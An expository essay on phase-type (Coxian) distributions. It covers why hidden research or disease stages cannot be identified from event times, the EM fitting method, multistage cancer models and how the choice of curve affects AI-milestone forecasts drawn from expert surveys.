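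Rizk, Burke and Walsh prove that different Coxian chains with the same distribution and the same number of stages always have the same stage lengths in a different order. Some orders would require negative rates, so they don't correspond to real chains. For one three-stage chain, all six orders are possible, while for one four-stage chain, only the original order is possible. A researcher who fits such a model and sorts the stages by length may therefore describe a chain that couldn't have produced the data.

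### Choosing one chain to stand for all

Mathematicians handle this by using a standard form. In 1982 Cumani showed that any chain without returns is equivalent to a single row of stages, ordered from slowest to fastest, which the process may enter at any stage. This *canonical form* has n rates and n − 1 free starting probabilities, which is the right number of unknowns, and the fixed order removes the remaining ambiguity.

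The forecast with routes of 3 and 17 years can be written as a third chain, in addition to the two routes and the single path with a possible second stage. This chain, the canonical form, has a 41% chance of starting with a 17-year stage and then moving to a 3-year stage. Otherwise it starts at the 3-year stage.

Canonical forms make it easier to check whether two distributions are the same, and to fit a model without searching through equivalent versions of it. They work like fractions in lowest terms. Writing 3/6 as 1/2 makes it easy to compare with 2/4, but doesn't show how many slices someone cut the cake into. Similarly, if an analyst fits a canonical form and finds a slow stage followed by two fast ones, that order comes from the convention, not the data.

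### Why a good fit is no evidence for stages

Phase-type distributions can approximate any distribution of positive times as closely as desired. *Solving stochastic gene expression models using queueing theory* (2023) gives this result, the *density theorem*, as one reason for their popularity. The theorem also means that the existence of a well-fitting chain is not evidence that the process has stages.

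The theorem holds because an Erlang distribution with many fast stages is a narrow peak around its mean. A modeller can cover the time axis with such peaks and give each one the probability that the target distribution assigns to that period. A single row of fast stages can produce all the peaks if the process can start at any stage.

Suppose officials will draw the date of an event by lot, with no research stages involved and every day in the next 20 years equally likely. A chain of 100 exponential stages, each averaging 0.2 years, with an equal chance of starting in any stage, gives a 25% chance of the event within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 75% within 15, the same as the lottery. It gives 96% within 20 years, compared with 100% for the lottery. With 10,000 stages averaging 0.002 years each, the 20-year figure rises to 99.6%.

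Over very long waits, however, a finite chain cannot match a single stage with an unknown rate. If the chain is certain to end, its hazard eventually levels off at a positive value, while the single stage's hazard falls towards zero. The chain can still follow the single-stage forecast closely for a century or a millennium, which is long enough for practical purposes.

In practice, small chains often fit well. Rizk, Burke and Walsh note that applications such as lengths of hospital stay rarely need ten stages or more. Analysts typically add stages until the fit hardly improves. The resulting number of stages describes the shape of the curve, and deciding whether it corresponds to anything that happens to patients requires medical knowledge.

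### The smallest possible number of stages

Total times do identify the distribution and anything calculated from it, including the mean, hazard and coefficient of variation. The coefficient of variation sets a lower limit on the number of exponential stages.

Aldous and Shepp (1987), in *The least variable phase type distribution is Erlang*, proved that no chain of n exponential stages has a coefficient of variation below 1/√n, even if it has loops and branches. Only the Erlang distribution reaches this bound.

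Their proof follows the expected date of the milestone, which moves a day later for every day spent in a stage and jumps when the stage ends. As *Phase-type representations for Strong Stability Preserving Runge–Kutta methods* (2026) outlines, the variance of the total time is the sum of the squared jumps, averaged over all possible histories. For example, if a stage averaging 2 years comes before one averaging 5, the expected remaining time drops from 7 years to 5 when the first stage ends, and from 5 to 0 when the second ends. The squares of these drops, 4 and 25, add up to a variance of 29.

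The limit follows from the number of gaps between possible values of the expected remaining time. A chain with n stages has at most n + 1 such values, including zero at the end, so it has at most n gaps between neighbouring values. Every history must cross all the gaps between the starting value and zero. Crossing several gaps in one jump adds more to the sum of squared jumps than crossing them separately, and a setback means crossing some of them again. The variance is therefore smallest when there are n equal gaps and every history crosses each gap once, in a separate jump. Each jump is then the mean divided by n, so the squares of the n jumps add up to the mean squared divided by n.

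For the minimum number of stages, divide one by the square of the coefficient of variation and round up. A coefficient of 0.5 requires at least 4. For the chain with stages of 2, 3 and 5 years, the 2.6 found earlier means at least three, which happens to be the true number. The minimum grows quickly for a sharply peaked forecast:

| Standard deviation of a wait with a mean of 10 years | Coefficient of variation | Fewest exponential stages |
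|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 years | 0.2 | 25 |
| 1 year | 0.1 | 100 |
| 6 months | 0.05 | 400 |
| 1 month | 0.008 | 14,400 |

The result is weaker than it looks, because it applies to the number of exponential stages, not the number of pieces of work. A construction project that always takes almost exactly ten years is one piece of work, but a chain needs thousands of exponential stages to imitate it. The result also requires the matrix to describe a random process moving between stages. O'Cinneide (1991), in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization*, gives an example suggesting that the result fails without this requirement. *Optimization-Free Concentrated Matrix-Exponentials* (2026) constructs a family of matrix formulas that give valid distributions and, for large enough matrices, have less spread than the Erlang.

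The limit is of little use for most AI forecasts because uncertainty about the rates raises the coefficient of variation. If the coefficient is 1 or more, the calculated minimum is one stage, even if the forecaster is certain that there are ten.

The number of stages has no upper limit, because the replacement described earlier adds stages without changing the distribution. Very short stages also barely change it. *Solving stochastic gene expression models using queueing theory* points out that an Erlang distribution with a given number of stages can describe a process with that number of slow steps and many fast ones. If a chain lasting 10 years gained a thousand extra stages averaging one minute each, its mean would increase by about 17 hours.

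Finding the minimum number of stages for a given distribution is harder than finding a lower limit. *Phase-type distributions and representations* (Commault and Mocanu, 2003) describes it as an open problem. The number of exponential terms in the survival function is another lower limit, but the chain may need many more stages, for example when a forecast gives a fair chance to the next few years and to the years after 2040, but almost none to a moment in between. *A constructive proof of the phase-type characterization theorem* (2015) gives an algorithm that always finds a chain for a phase-type distribution, though not necessarily the smallest.

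The number of stages on the shortest route to the milestone is also identifiable in principle. If that number is m, the chance of arrival within a very short time t is proportional to t to the power m. With three successive stages averaging 2, 3 and 5 years, the chance is about t³/180, so halving t divides it by eight, compared with two for a single exponential stage. Adding stages by the replacement method doesn't change this number, because the method always leaves a direct exit from the first stage.

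Nobody could use this in practice, because the chance that the three-stage chain finishes within a month is about three in a million. A tiny chance of a shortcut from the first stage would also change the answer from three to one without visibly changing the rest of the distribution.

### What event times can recover

A modeller can recover some chains if they know enough about the structure in advance. Radulescu and colleagues study this problem for genes, which switch between hidden states as they produce RNA. Microscope images show when a gene starts each new RNA molecule, but not which states it passed through since the last one. With N hidden states, the survival function has 2N − 1 parameters, so they consider only structures with 2N − 1 unknown rates. They also assume that the gene can start a molecule from only one hidden state and always goes to the same state afterwards.

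For three hidden states, five different structures meet these conditions and allow the gene to get from any hidden state to any other. If the gene returns to the state from which the event happens, the results are as follows:

- When the states form a row, with movement in both directions and the event at one end, the times determine all five rates uniquely.
- Three other structures have two solutions each.
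- The fifth has infinitely many solutions and can produce only some of the distributions.

The result for the row holds for any number of hidden states, but it gives the rates only if we already know that the states form a row. The first four structures can all produce the same distribution, so we can't tell from the times which one is right. In the row, for example, every pause in the gene's activity begins in the same way and some pauses then deepen, whereas in one of the alternatives the gene enters one of two separate kinds of pause. Two researchers could fit these models to the same recordings equally well and reach different conclusions about the biology.

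Other kinds of measurement can help distinguish between structures. Radulescu and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of distribution parameters and kept the 61,411 for which at least one of the four structures had positive rates. The share of time spent in one of the hidden states distinguished between structures in 89% of these cases, and the average time per visit to a state in 84%. Of these two measures, only the share of time could distinguish between them for a gene from HIV in human cells.

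The uniqueness result requires the process to start in a state from which the event can happen immediately, so it doesn't apply to a research chain that starts several stages before its milestone. In such a chain, the event can't happen immediately, whatever the rates are. This fixes one of the 2N − 1 numbers in advance, leaving 2N − 2 equations for 2N − 1 unknown rates.

A forecaster can overcome this problem only by assuming more about the chain. If she knows that the research is a sequence of independent exponential stages, with no shortcuts or setbacks, then the decay rates in the survival function are the rates of the stages. With unlimited data on total times, she could learn that the stages average 2, 3 and 5 years, but not their order.

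## What the record of past progress can settle

Forecasters of an AI milestone have a *censored observation* rather than unlimited data on total times: the milestone has not yet arrived. They also have the dates of earlier advances, some of which may have been stages on the way to it.

### What "not yet" rules out

Statisticians usually estimate a rate by finding the value with the greatest *likelihood*, the one that makes what happened most probable. If a milestone needs one stage with rate λ and hasn't arrived after t years, the likelihood of λ is e^(−λt). This is 1 when λ is zero and falls as λ rises, so the best-fitting rate is zero, which would mean the milestone never arrives.

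More stages don't help. For k equal stages with rate μ, the likelihood is the Erlang survival function:

e^(−μt) × [1 + μt + (μt)²/2 + … + (μt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

For a chain of k stages, each with rate μ, the probability that the milestone is still outstanding after time t has slope −t(μt)^(k−1)e^(−μt)/(k−1)! with respect to μ. This is negative for every positive rate, so the probability is highest when μ is zero. Chains with branches and setbacks also fit the absence of the milestone at least as well when all their rates are reduced by the same factor. For example, halving every rate has the same effect as halving the time that has passed, and the milestone is at least as likely to be outstanding after 35 years as after 70.

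The observation does count against fast chains. Suppose that research on a milestone began in 1956, that the rates have been constant since then, and that 70 years have passed without it. A single stage with a mean of 10 years would have had less than a 0.1% chance of lasting so long. The table gives the shortest mean total for which a 70-year wait still has a 5% chance:

| Equal stages | Shortest mean total, years |
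|---|---|
| 1 | 23 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 10 | 45 |

Seventy years without reaching the milestone put no upper limit on the mean time to reach it. A single stage has a 50% chance of lasting more than 70 years if its mean is 100 years, a 93% chance if its mean is 1,000 years, and a 100% chance if it never ends. The evidence favours "never" over a mean of 100 years by only two to one, and any decent reason to think the milestone is possible easily outweighs that. A date has to come from such reasons, as in Davidson's framework, where the forecaster must choose a starting chance before counting the failures.

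### Four stages in ten years

The dates of finished stages can give a rate above zero, which the observation that a stage hasn't finished yet can't. If four equal stages ended during a ten-year period, the best estimate of the rate is 4/10, or 0.4 per year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 1.02. At the lower rate, the chance of four or more stages ending in ten years would have been only 2.5%, and at the upper rate, the chance of four or fewer would have been 2.5%.

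If three more stages remain, the expected wait is estimated at 3/0.4 = 7.5 years, but given the interval for the rate, it could be anywhere from about 3 to 27 years. The actual wait also depends on chance in those three stages. If the fourth stage ended exactly at the ten-year mark, a 95% range for the actual wait is 1.3 to 35 years.

The relative error in the estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of finished stages, so more stages would reduce it slowly. The error is about 50% for four stages and would be 10% for a hundred.

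Even these wide ranges depend on generous assumptions, including one about what counts as a stage. If another forecaster splits each stage in two, so that eight have ended and six remain, she gets the same central estimate of 7.5 years from the same evidence, but her range for the expected wait is 4 to 17 years instead of 3 to 27.

Hindsight makes the choice worse because people who list past breakthroughs tend to pick the ones that led to further progress, and may start measuring time from the first of them. If the ten years above began with the first of the four advances, only three waits have ended, and the estimated rate is 0.3 per year. A list published in advance, such as the seven gaps in the *AI 2027* forecast, avoids these problems, though somebody still has to judge when each gap has closed.

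The arithmetic also assumes a constant rate, and four dates are too few to test that well. If the rate doubled halfway through the ten years, the current rate is about 0.53 stages per year and the expected remaining time is 5.6 years. Finding that most of the stages ended in the second half would be only weak evidence of such a change, because even with a constant rate there is a 31% chance that at least three of the four would end then.

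The most damaging assumption is that the forecaster knows how many stages remain. The expected wait ranges from 1 to 9 years if one stage remains, and from 10 to 92 years if ten remain. Even a long record of past dates contains no direct information about the number of remaining stages.

### Counting insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a research group, attempted this kind of forecast by compiling a list of major technical insights in the history of AI and building an interactive model around it. According to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, the model assumes that progress depends on accumulating fundamental advances in understanding, which it tries to separate from the effect of using more computing power.

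According to an Epoch AI review of AI forecasts, the Median Group fitted a straight line to the number of discoveries since 1945 that it judged at least as significant as LSTMs, a type of neural network from the 1990s that can keep track of long sequences. A user of the model guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model extends the line to estimate when they will find the rest.

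The estimate of the remaining time depends heavily on the guess about what share of the necessary insights is already known. In a simplified version of the model, if insights have come at a steady pace for 80 years, starting from none, and a share f of the total is now known, the remaining time is 80 × (1 − f)/f years. That is about 9 years if the share is 90%, 80 years if it is 50%, and 720 years if it is 10%. The list of past insights can establish the pace quite well, but the pace matters much less than the guessed share.

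Users who don't want to guess a single share can choose a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. In the simplified version, the chance that the total number of insights is more than m times the number found so far is 1/m^a, where a smaller value of *a* means a longer tail. After t years of steady discovery, the chance of having to wait more than another s years is then

(t/(t + s))^a

The number of insights on the list cancels out, leaving an expression with the same form as the survival function for one stage with an unknown rate. A forecaster who has counted every discovery since 1945 therefore gets the same kind of answer as one who has counted only the years.

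According to Epoch AI, the model gave a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. The formula above comes close to the last three figures if *a* is about 0.22 and the count starts from 2020. Epoch AI's staff gave the model an average weight of 0.03 among five model-based forecasts, compared with 0.28 for Davidson's. They point out that progress could be slower than the straight line implies if the easy insights are already gone, or faster if growing investment speeds up discovery.

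### Fitting a chain to many completed times

Fitting a chain is a different problem when the event has happened thousands of times, as with calls to a service centre. The simplest approach is *moment matching*, choosing a chain with the same mean and standard deviation as the data. If calls average 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, a chain of four equal stages averaging 2.5 minutes each matches both numbers. But so do many other chains, and they can imply different numbers of calls lasting more than half an hour.

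Asmussen, Nerman and Olsson (1996), in *Fitting Phase-Type Distributions via the EM Algorithm*, use the whole set of times instead. If an analyst could watch the chain itself, each rate would be easy to estimate, as the number of moves from one stage to another divided by the total time spent in the stage they start from. Since she sees only the total times, the *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm fills in the missing details with averages:

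1. Guess the starting probabilities and rates.
2. For each observed time, calculate the average number of moves and the average time in each stage that the guess implies, given that total.
3. Treat those averages as data, calculate new rates from them and repeat.

Suppose the guess is a stage averaging 2 minutes followed by one averaging 5, and the data are two calls of 4 and 12 minutes. Under that guess, the two stages last 1.6 and 2.4 minutes on average in a 4-minute call, and 3 and 9 minutes in a 12-minute call. Averaging across the two calls gives new stage means of 2.3 and 5.7 minutes, which add up to 8 minutes, the average length of the calls. Asmussen and colleagues show that the fitted mean equals the sample mean after every round, and that the likelihood never falls.

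However, the likelihood can stop rising before it reaches its maximum. If an analyst starts the two-stage example with both means at 3.5 minutes, the algorithm divides every call evenly between the stages. The means then stay equal, even with a large set of calls that unequal means would fit better. If she starts with the longer stage first, she gets the earlier fit with the two means swapped and the same likelihood. In larger chains, the likelihood can also have several peaks, and the algorithm climbs whichever one it starts near. Between peaks, the likelihood can have long, nearly flat stretches where thousands of rounds make little difference.

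Asmussen and colleagues had these problems when modelling the lengths of calls to an Israeli cable television company. They fitted both a general chain and a Coxian one to each of four types of call, with between 472 and 3,189 calls per type. For three of the four types, the two fitted curves looked identical when plotted, although their rates were very different. For 904 calls about bills, they fitted the same kind of three-stage chain from two starting points, and after 5,000 rounds each, the two fits had probably reached different peaks.

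They also tried to recover a known 15-stage chain with feedback, using its exact distribution. After 10,000 rounds, the general chain came close but did not fully match it. Thümmler, Buchholz and Telek complain in *A Novel Approach for Fitting Probability Distributions to Real Trace Data* that many fitting methods lack speed and stability.

None of this is much of a problem for Asmussen and colleagues, who mainly want the distribution and its hazard, not a description of what happens during a call.

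*EM Estimation in Phase Type Models* (1995), a doctoral thesis by Olsson, extends the algorithm to samples that include censored times, which are waits that have not finished. But the algorithm does not converge if every wait in the sample is unfinished. If a single stage has lasted 70 years so far, its expected total length is 70 years plus the guessed mean, because the wait is memoryless. That total becomes the next guess, so the estimated mean grows by 70 years in every round.

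### Seven stages of cancer

Cancer researchers have long tried to count hidden stages from the timing of an event. In *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (1954), Armitage and Doll assumed that a cell becomes cancerous after k changes in a fixed order. If each change has a small constant chance p per year, the chance that the first k − 1 have happened by age t is roughly (pt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!. The hazard is p times that, so it rises as age to the power k − 1. Plotting the logarithm of the hazard against the logarithm of age therefore gives a straight line with slope k − 1.

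The slope therefore gives the number of stages on the shortest route. Among millions of people, enough cases occur at early ages to measure the slope, even though each person's chance is tiny.

Armitage and Doll used deaths from 17 types of cancer among people aged 25 to 74 in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951, and treated death rates as a guide to the rate of new cases. For cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the slopes of log death rate against log age ranged from 4.97 to 6.48. A slope of 6 means that the death rate rises 64-fold when age doubles, and implies seven stages.

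Other cancers, including those of the lung, breast, ovary and prostate, didn't follow the line. Armitage and Doll argued that the rates of some changes had varied over people's lives, because of hormones or smoking. Letting the rates vary freely makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any curve then fits. But there was a separate check for lung cancer. Older people in 1950 belonged to generations that had smoked less, and the shortfall in their death rates disappeared when Armitage and Doll followed people born in the same years.

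They said their findings did not prove there were seven stages. Fewer stages would give the same slope if one of the rates rose with age. For instance, three stages are enough if one rate grows as the fourth power of age. Strokes, heart attacks and stomach ulcers become more common with age in a similar way, and it would be surprising if they all had the same cause.

### Two stages will also do

*A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution* (Armitage and Doll, 1957) offers an alternative to the same two researchers' earlier seven-stage model. In two-stage models with growing cell populations, a cell that has had the first change multiplies, and any of its descendants can undergo the second. The hazard rises steeply because the number of cells at risk keeps growing.

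If first changes happen at a steady rate and the changed cells multiply at 13% per year, the hazard is proportional to e^(0.13t) − 1. It rises about 610-fold between the ages of 25 and 74, compared with 670-fold under the seven-stage formula. The two curves bend differently between those ages, but they become harder to tell apart if growth slows later in life. *The age incidence of any cancer can be explained* (2008) goes further, claiming in its full title that one mutation is enough.

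As in other chains, very fast stages barely affect the result. *Multistage model of cancer development* (2003) confirms this mathematically for incidence, the rate of new cases. So even if the slope of six comes from a sequence of changes, it reflects only the number of slow ones.

### Three combinations of five quantities

Researchers then asked what incidence data could show if the two-stage model were true. The model has five quantities: the number of normal cells, the rate of the first change, the rates at which changed cells divide and die, and the rate of the second change. *Parameter Identifiability and Redundancy in a General Class of Stochastic Carcinogenesis Models* (Little, Heidenreich and Li, 2009) describes earlier work showing that data on age and incidence identify only three combinations of these quantities.

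The data can fix only the product of the number of normal cells and the rate of first changes, because doubling one and halving the other produces just as many changed cells. Division and death rates are also hard to separate, because cells that divide and die quickly can increase as fast as cells that do both slowly. Adjusting the other rates can make the match exact.

*Heterogeneity in multistage carcinogenesis and mixture modeling* examines a version of the model with several changes before the cells start multiplying. Incidence data identify the number of these early changes, but only three combinations of the other five quantities. Identifying the number of early changes is more than the dispute between two stages and seven might suggest is possible, but it depends on the rest of the model being right. To estimate the remaining quantities, the paper takes the number of stem cells from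 a biological estimate and mainly assumes that changed cells never die.

Real data determine less than these proofs allow. Hanin (2002) warns that identifiability doesn't guarantee stable estimates, since small errors in the data may change the estimates a great deal. Brouwer, Meza and Eisenberg (2017), in *Parameter estimation for multistage clonal expansion models from cancer incidence data*, tested this on pancreatic cancer data and found that some quantities identifiable in theory were not identifiable in practice. A third stage gave the model another unknown rate, but the data still supported only three combinations of parameters.

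One of these combinations gives the net growth rate of the precancerous cells. Brouwer and colleagues, in *Correction* (2017), published the following estimates after finding an error in their original confidence intervals:

| Model | Net growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 12.9% | 12.6–13.2% |
| Three stages | 13.8% | 13.4–14.2% |
| Four stages | 15.0% | 14.3–15.7% |

The three intervals are narrow and do not overlap. Each accounts for chance variation in the number of cases, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong number of stages. A narrow forecast range calculated from a single chain could be wrong for the same reason.

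### Measurements from outside

Progress in this field has depended on other kinds of evidence. In the early 1950s, Fisher and Hollomon explained the same slope without successive changes, by supposing that six or seven cancer cells had to come together before they could grow. If so, incidence should rise as the fifth or sixth power of the dose of a carcinogen. Experiments suggested that it rose in proportion to the dose, so Armitage and Doll rejected the explanation, although it fitted the age data as well as theirs did.

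The timing of an exposure can also help. If the first of seven changes in penile cancer requires a foreskin, circumcision should protect much better in infancy than in adolescence. Armitage and Doll calculated that the relative risk at age 53 should be 0.77 for circumcision between the ages of 6 and 16 and 0.98 between 17 and 35, compared with 1 for no circumcision. The figures from patients were 0.67 and 0.96. Armitage and Doll thought the close agreement had to be largely coincidence, because there were so few patients, but the pattern did match the theory's prediction.

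Screening lets doctors observe an intermediate stage directly, because it finds tumours before they cause symptoms. *A general two-stage progressive model of cancer natural history to project downstaging* (2023) models the progression from healthy tissue to a detectable tumour, and then to diagnosis at an early or late stage. Data on diagnoses alone don't identify all the rates. If the modellers also assume how long tumours stay detectable before diagnosis, both overall and in the late stage, they can determine the rates after onset. The rates before onset may still not be unique, although their combined distribution is.

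Even screening data can fail to identify detailed models. *Modelling multi-cancer screening data to infer on natural history of disease* (2026) tested models with three, five and nine states on simulated data for 18 types of cancer. In the most favourable data sets, the three-state model met the test for identifiability for 10 cancers, the five-state model for 8 and the nine-state model for 5. In the least favourable data sets, neither of the two larger models met the test for any cancer.

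### Many patients and one history

A forecaster of AI has far less data than any of these researchers, because AI research has had only one run. Armitage and Doll put the standard error of the death rate from stomach cancer in women at 18% for the youngest age group and 2% for the oldest, which corresponds to roughly 30 and 2,500 deaths. Each death is a separate run of more or less the same process, which is why the averages have a clear shape.

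The starting date is also less certain. A person's age is counted from birth, but AI research could be dated from 1945, 1956 or the first large neural networks. Biologists can also expect cells to behave much the same in people born a few years apart, whereas AI has only one history, during which the money, chips and number of researchers have grown enormously.

AI forecasters can observe much of the process as it happens, but they can't experiment on the whole of it. Cancer researchers can give two groups of mice different doses of a carcinogen and compare when tumours appear. The equivalent for AI would be to rerun its history with half as many chips, which is impossible. Comparing countries or companies is a poor substitute because their histories aren't independent. Their researchers read each other's papers, use the same hardware and move between employers.

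## How much the choice of curve matters

A forecaster who can't tell which chain of stages is right can leave the stages out and draw a smooth curve through a few stated probabilities, her own or someone else's. She still has to choose a type of curve, and she then reads the probabilities for all other dates off that curve.

### Two statements and three curves

Suppose she gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years and a 50% chance of arriving within 10. One common curve that can pass through both points is the *Weibull distribution*, whose survival function is

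P(T > t) = e^(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard rises (k > 1), stays constant (k = 1) or falls (k < 1). The cumulative hazard is (t/c)^k. To match her statements, it must be −ln 0.9 = 0.105 at 3 years and −ln 0.5 = 0.693 at 10 years. The ratio of these values is 6.58, so (10/3)^k = 6.58, which gives k = 1.56 and c = 12.6 years. The curve reaches 90% when the cumulative hazard is −ln 0.1 = 2.303, at 21.5 years.

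Another common choice is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the wait follows the normal bell curve. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the ratio of the 90% point to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10% point. The median of ten years is 3.33 times the 10% point of three years, so the 90% point is 33.3 years.

The gamma distribution, which arises from summing equal stages, has no such shortcut. A numerical search gives 1.87 stages and a rate of 0.154 per year.

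| | Weibull | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 1 year | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Within 3 years (stated) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Within 5 years | 21% | 21% | 23% |
| Within 10 years (stated) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of still waiting after 20 years | 13% | 16% | 23% |
| Chance of still waiting after 40 years | 0.2% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Time to a 90% chance, years | 21.5 | 23.9 | 33.3 |
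| Mean wait, years | 11.4 | 12.1 | 15.5 |

Between 3 and 10 years, the three curves never differ by more than three percentage points. Outside that range they separate quickly. Compared with the Weibull, the lognormal gives less than half the chance of arrival within a year and 30 times the chance of waiting more than 40 years.

The curves also imply different things about a long wait. The Weibull's hazard keeps rising without limit, while the gamma's rises towards a limit of 0.154 per year. The lognormal's hazard peaks at about 0.09 per year after seven years and then falls, much like the hazard for two stages with an unknown rate. If the milestone hasn't arrived after 20 years, the hazard is 0.16 per year with the Weibull, 0.12 with the gamma and 0.07 with the lognormal. A forecaster who thinks a long wait would be a sign of slow research has a reason to prefer the lognormal, but her two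 statements don't include that reason.

She can move the disagreement to a different part of the curve by stating different probabilities. If she gives a 10% chance within 3 years and a 90% chance within 30, the two curves match at those two dates, but the lognormal has a median of 9.5 years and the Weibull 12.2. It therefore makes sense to state probabilities for the dates that matter most to the decision, not just for the median.

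### Three answers and a two-number curve

The same problem arises in surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 2,778 respondents that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. For each milestone, half the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half were given three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs of year and probability, then averaged the fitted curves.

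Tom Adamczewski re-examined this method for AI Impacts in 2024. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly, but those two points then determine the rest of the curve. For example, the gamma in the table gives a 99.7% chance of arrival within 50 years. If the forecaster had also given only a 90% chance by then, no gamma distribution could match all three of her estimates.

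The analysts therefore chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that when a gamma couldn't fit all three points well, this rule often produced a curve that fit two of them closely and the third badly. The badly fitted point was always at the 10% or the 90% end.

In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The difference is only about ten percentage points, but the respondent's odds were 9 to 1 and the curve's were about 7,000 to 1, a 777-fold error. The curve therefore represents someone with real doubts as almost certain. Squared error penalizes this no more than changing a probability from 50% to 60%, which changes the odds only from 1 to 1.5.

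He recommends *log loss* instead. If p is the stated probability and q the fitted one, the penalty for each point is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

This is smallest when q equals p, and it grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1 while p stays in between. The increase over a perfect fit is more than 25 times as large for the 777-fold error as for changing 50% to 60%. He estimates informally that squared error produced extremely poor fits for over 15% of the responses, and that most of the rest hardly changed when he switched to log loss.

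A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so even with a better rule it can't pass through three arbitrary points. Adding a third number may not be enough. Adamczewski tried the generalised gamma distribution, which has three, and found sets of answers that it apparently couldn't match, though he has no proof. He instead uses "flexible" distributions that interpolate smoothly between any points the respondent gives. The method is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public.

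He also points out that nobody had justified using a gamma distribution. A theory can be a good reason to override part of what an expert said. For example, a gamma would suit researchers' views if they thought of a milestone as the end of several equal stages. But they gave only numbers in the survey, and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers.

The combined forecast changed very little whether Adamczewski used the gamma, the Weibull, the generalised gamma or his flexible distributions. He finds this somewhat surprising and doesn't fully understand it, although one likely reason is that most of the individual fits were acceptable.

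The choice of curve matters more for dates far from the ones in the questions. Among people who had to give the chance that machines could do every occupation within 10, 20 and 50 years, the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. These are medians of three separate questions, but suppose that one person held all three views. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so that date depends on the curve. A Weibull that matches her answers for 20 and 50 years reaches 50% after 142 years, a gamma after 159 and a lognormal after 229. The Weibull, which stays fairly close to the gamma, is among the alternatives that Adamczewski names, but the lognormal isn't.

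### Wording and averaging

The wording of the questions had a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues report a 50% date of 2047 for the automation of every task, but 2116 for every occupation (2110 in Adamczewski's table). Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases first may well have made full automation seem further away.

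The forecasts also depended on whether the survey gave people a probability and asked for a year, or gave them a year and asked for a probability. For the task question, people asked for a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 34 years away. Both groups were asked about the same event, and people were randomly assigned to one version of the question.

A third approach in the survey was to ask people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, rather than asking for a date. If progress continued at the same average pace, the median field would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. The calculation has the same weakness as the Median Group's forecast, since it depends on a guess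 about what share of the work is already done.

The forecast also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski prefers the median. Suppose three experts give chances of 2%, 10% and 90% for 2060, and 30%, 95% and 99% for 2150. The average rises from 34% to 75%, and the median from 10% to 95%, because the 90% answer raises the average for 2060 and the 30% answer lowers it for 2150. In the survey data, the median gave a narrower forecast than the average for every milestone that Adamczewski plotted.

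The other obvious methods break down on these data:

- Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median answer was 70.
- Another method multiplies the experts' odds and takes the appropriate root, which gives more weight to extreme views. For two experts at 1% and 10% it gives 3.2%, and it falls to 1.0% if the first expert says 0.1% instead. The ordinary average hardly moves, from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% makes the combined odds zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

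Adamczewski found that, for the task and occupation questions, averaging the probabilities gives roughly the same result as using the odds method after raising answers below 10% to 10% and lowering answers above 90% to 90%. He thinks this discards a lot, since the survey asked people for dates at the 10% and 90% levels.

His preferred forecast merges the task and occupation answers, and uses medians and flexible curves. The 20%, 50% and 80% dates compare with the earlier method as follows:

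| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 80% date for occupations is almost eight centuries after the latest year in the fixed-year questions. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, but that doesn't mean researchers agree more than they seemed to. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. For occupations, many of the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 were close to zero, many were close to one, and few were in between.

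Adamczewski rates his confidence in each change he made. He has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they barely change the numbers. Switching from the average to the median changes them a lot, but his confidence that this is an improvement is "very low".

All these dates are now historical. AI Impacts has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on a survey from December 2024, and Portfolio gives its main results. The 50% dates from the four surveys are:

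| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The task date was 45 years away in the first survey and 18 years away in the latest. The gap between the two wordings has narrowed since 2022 but is still more than ten times the change in the task date between the last two surveys.

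Even the latest answers were about 21 months old when they appeared in September 2026, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the progress of 2025 and 2026. About 10% of the people invited replied. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and the journal from which AI Impacts drew its list.

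### Success on long tasks

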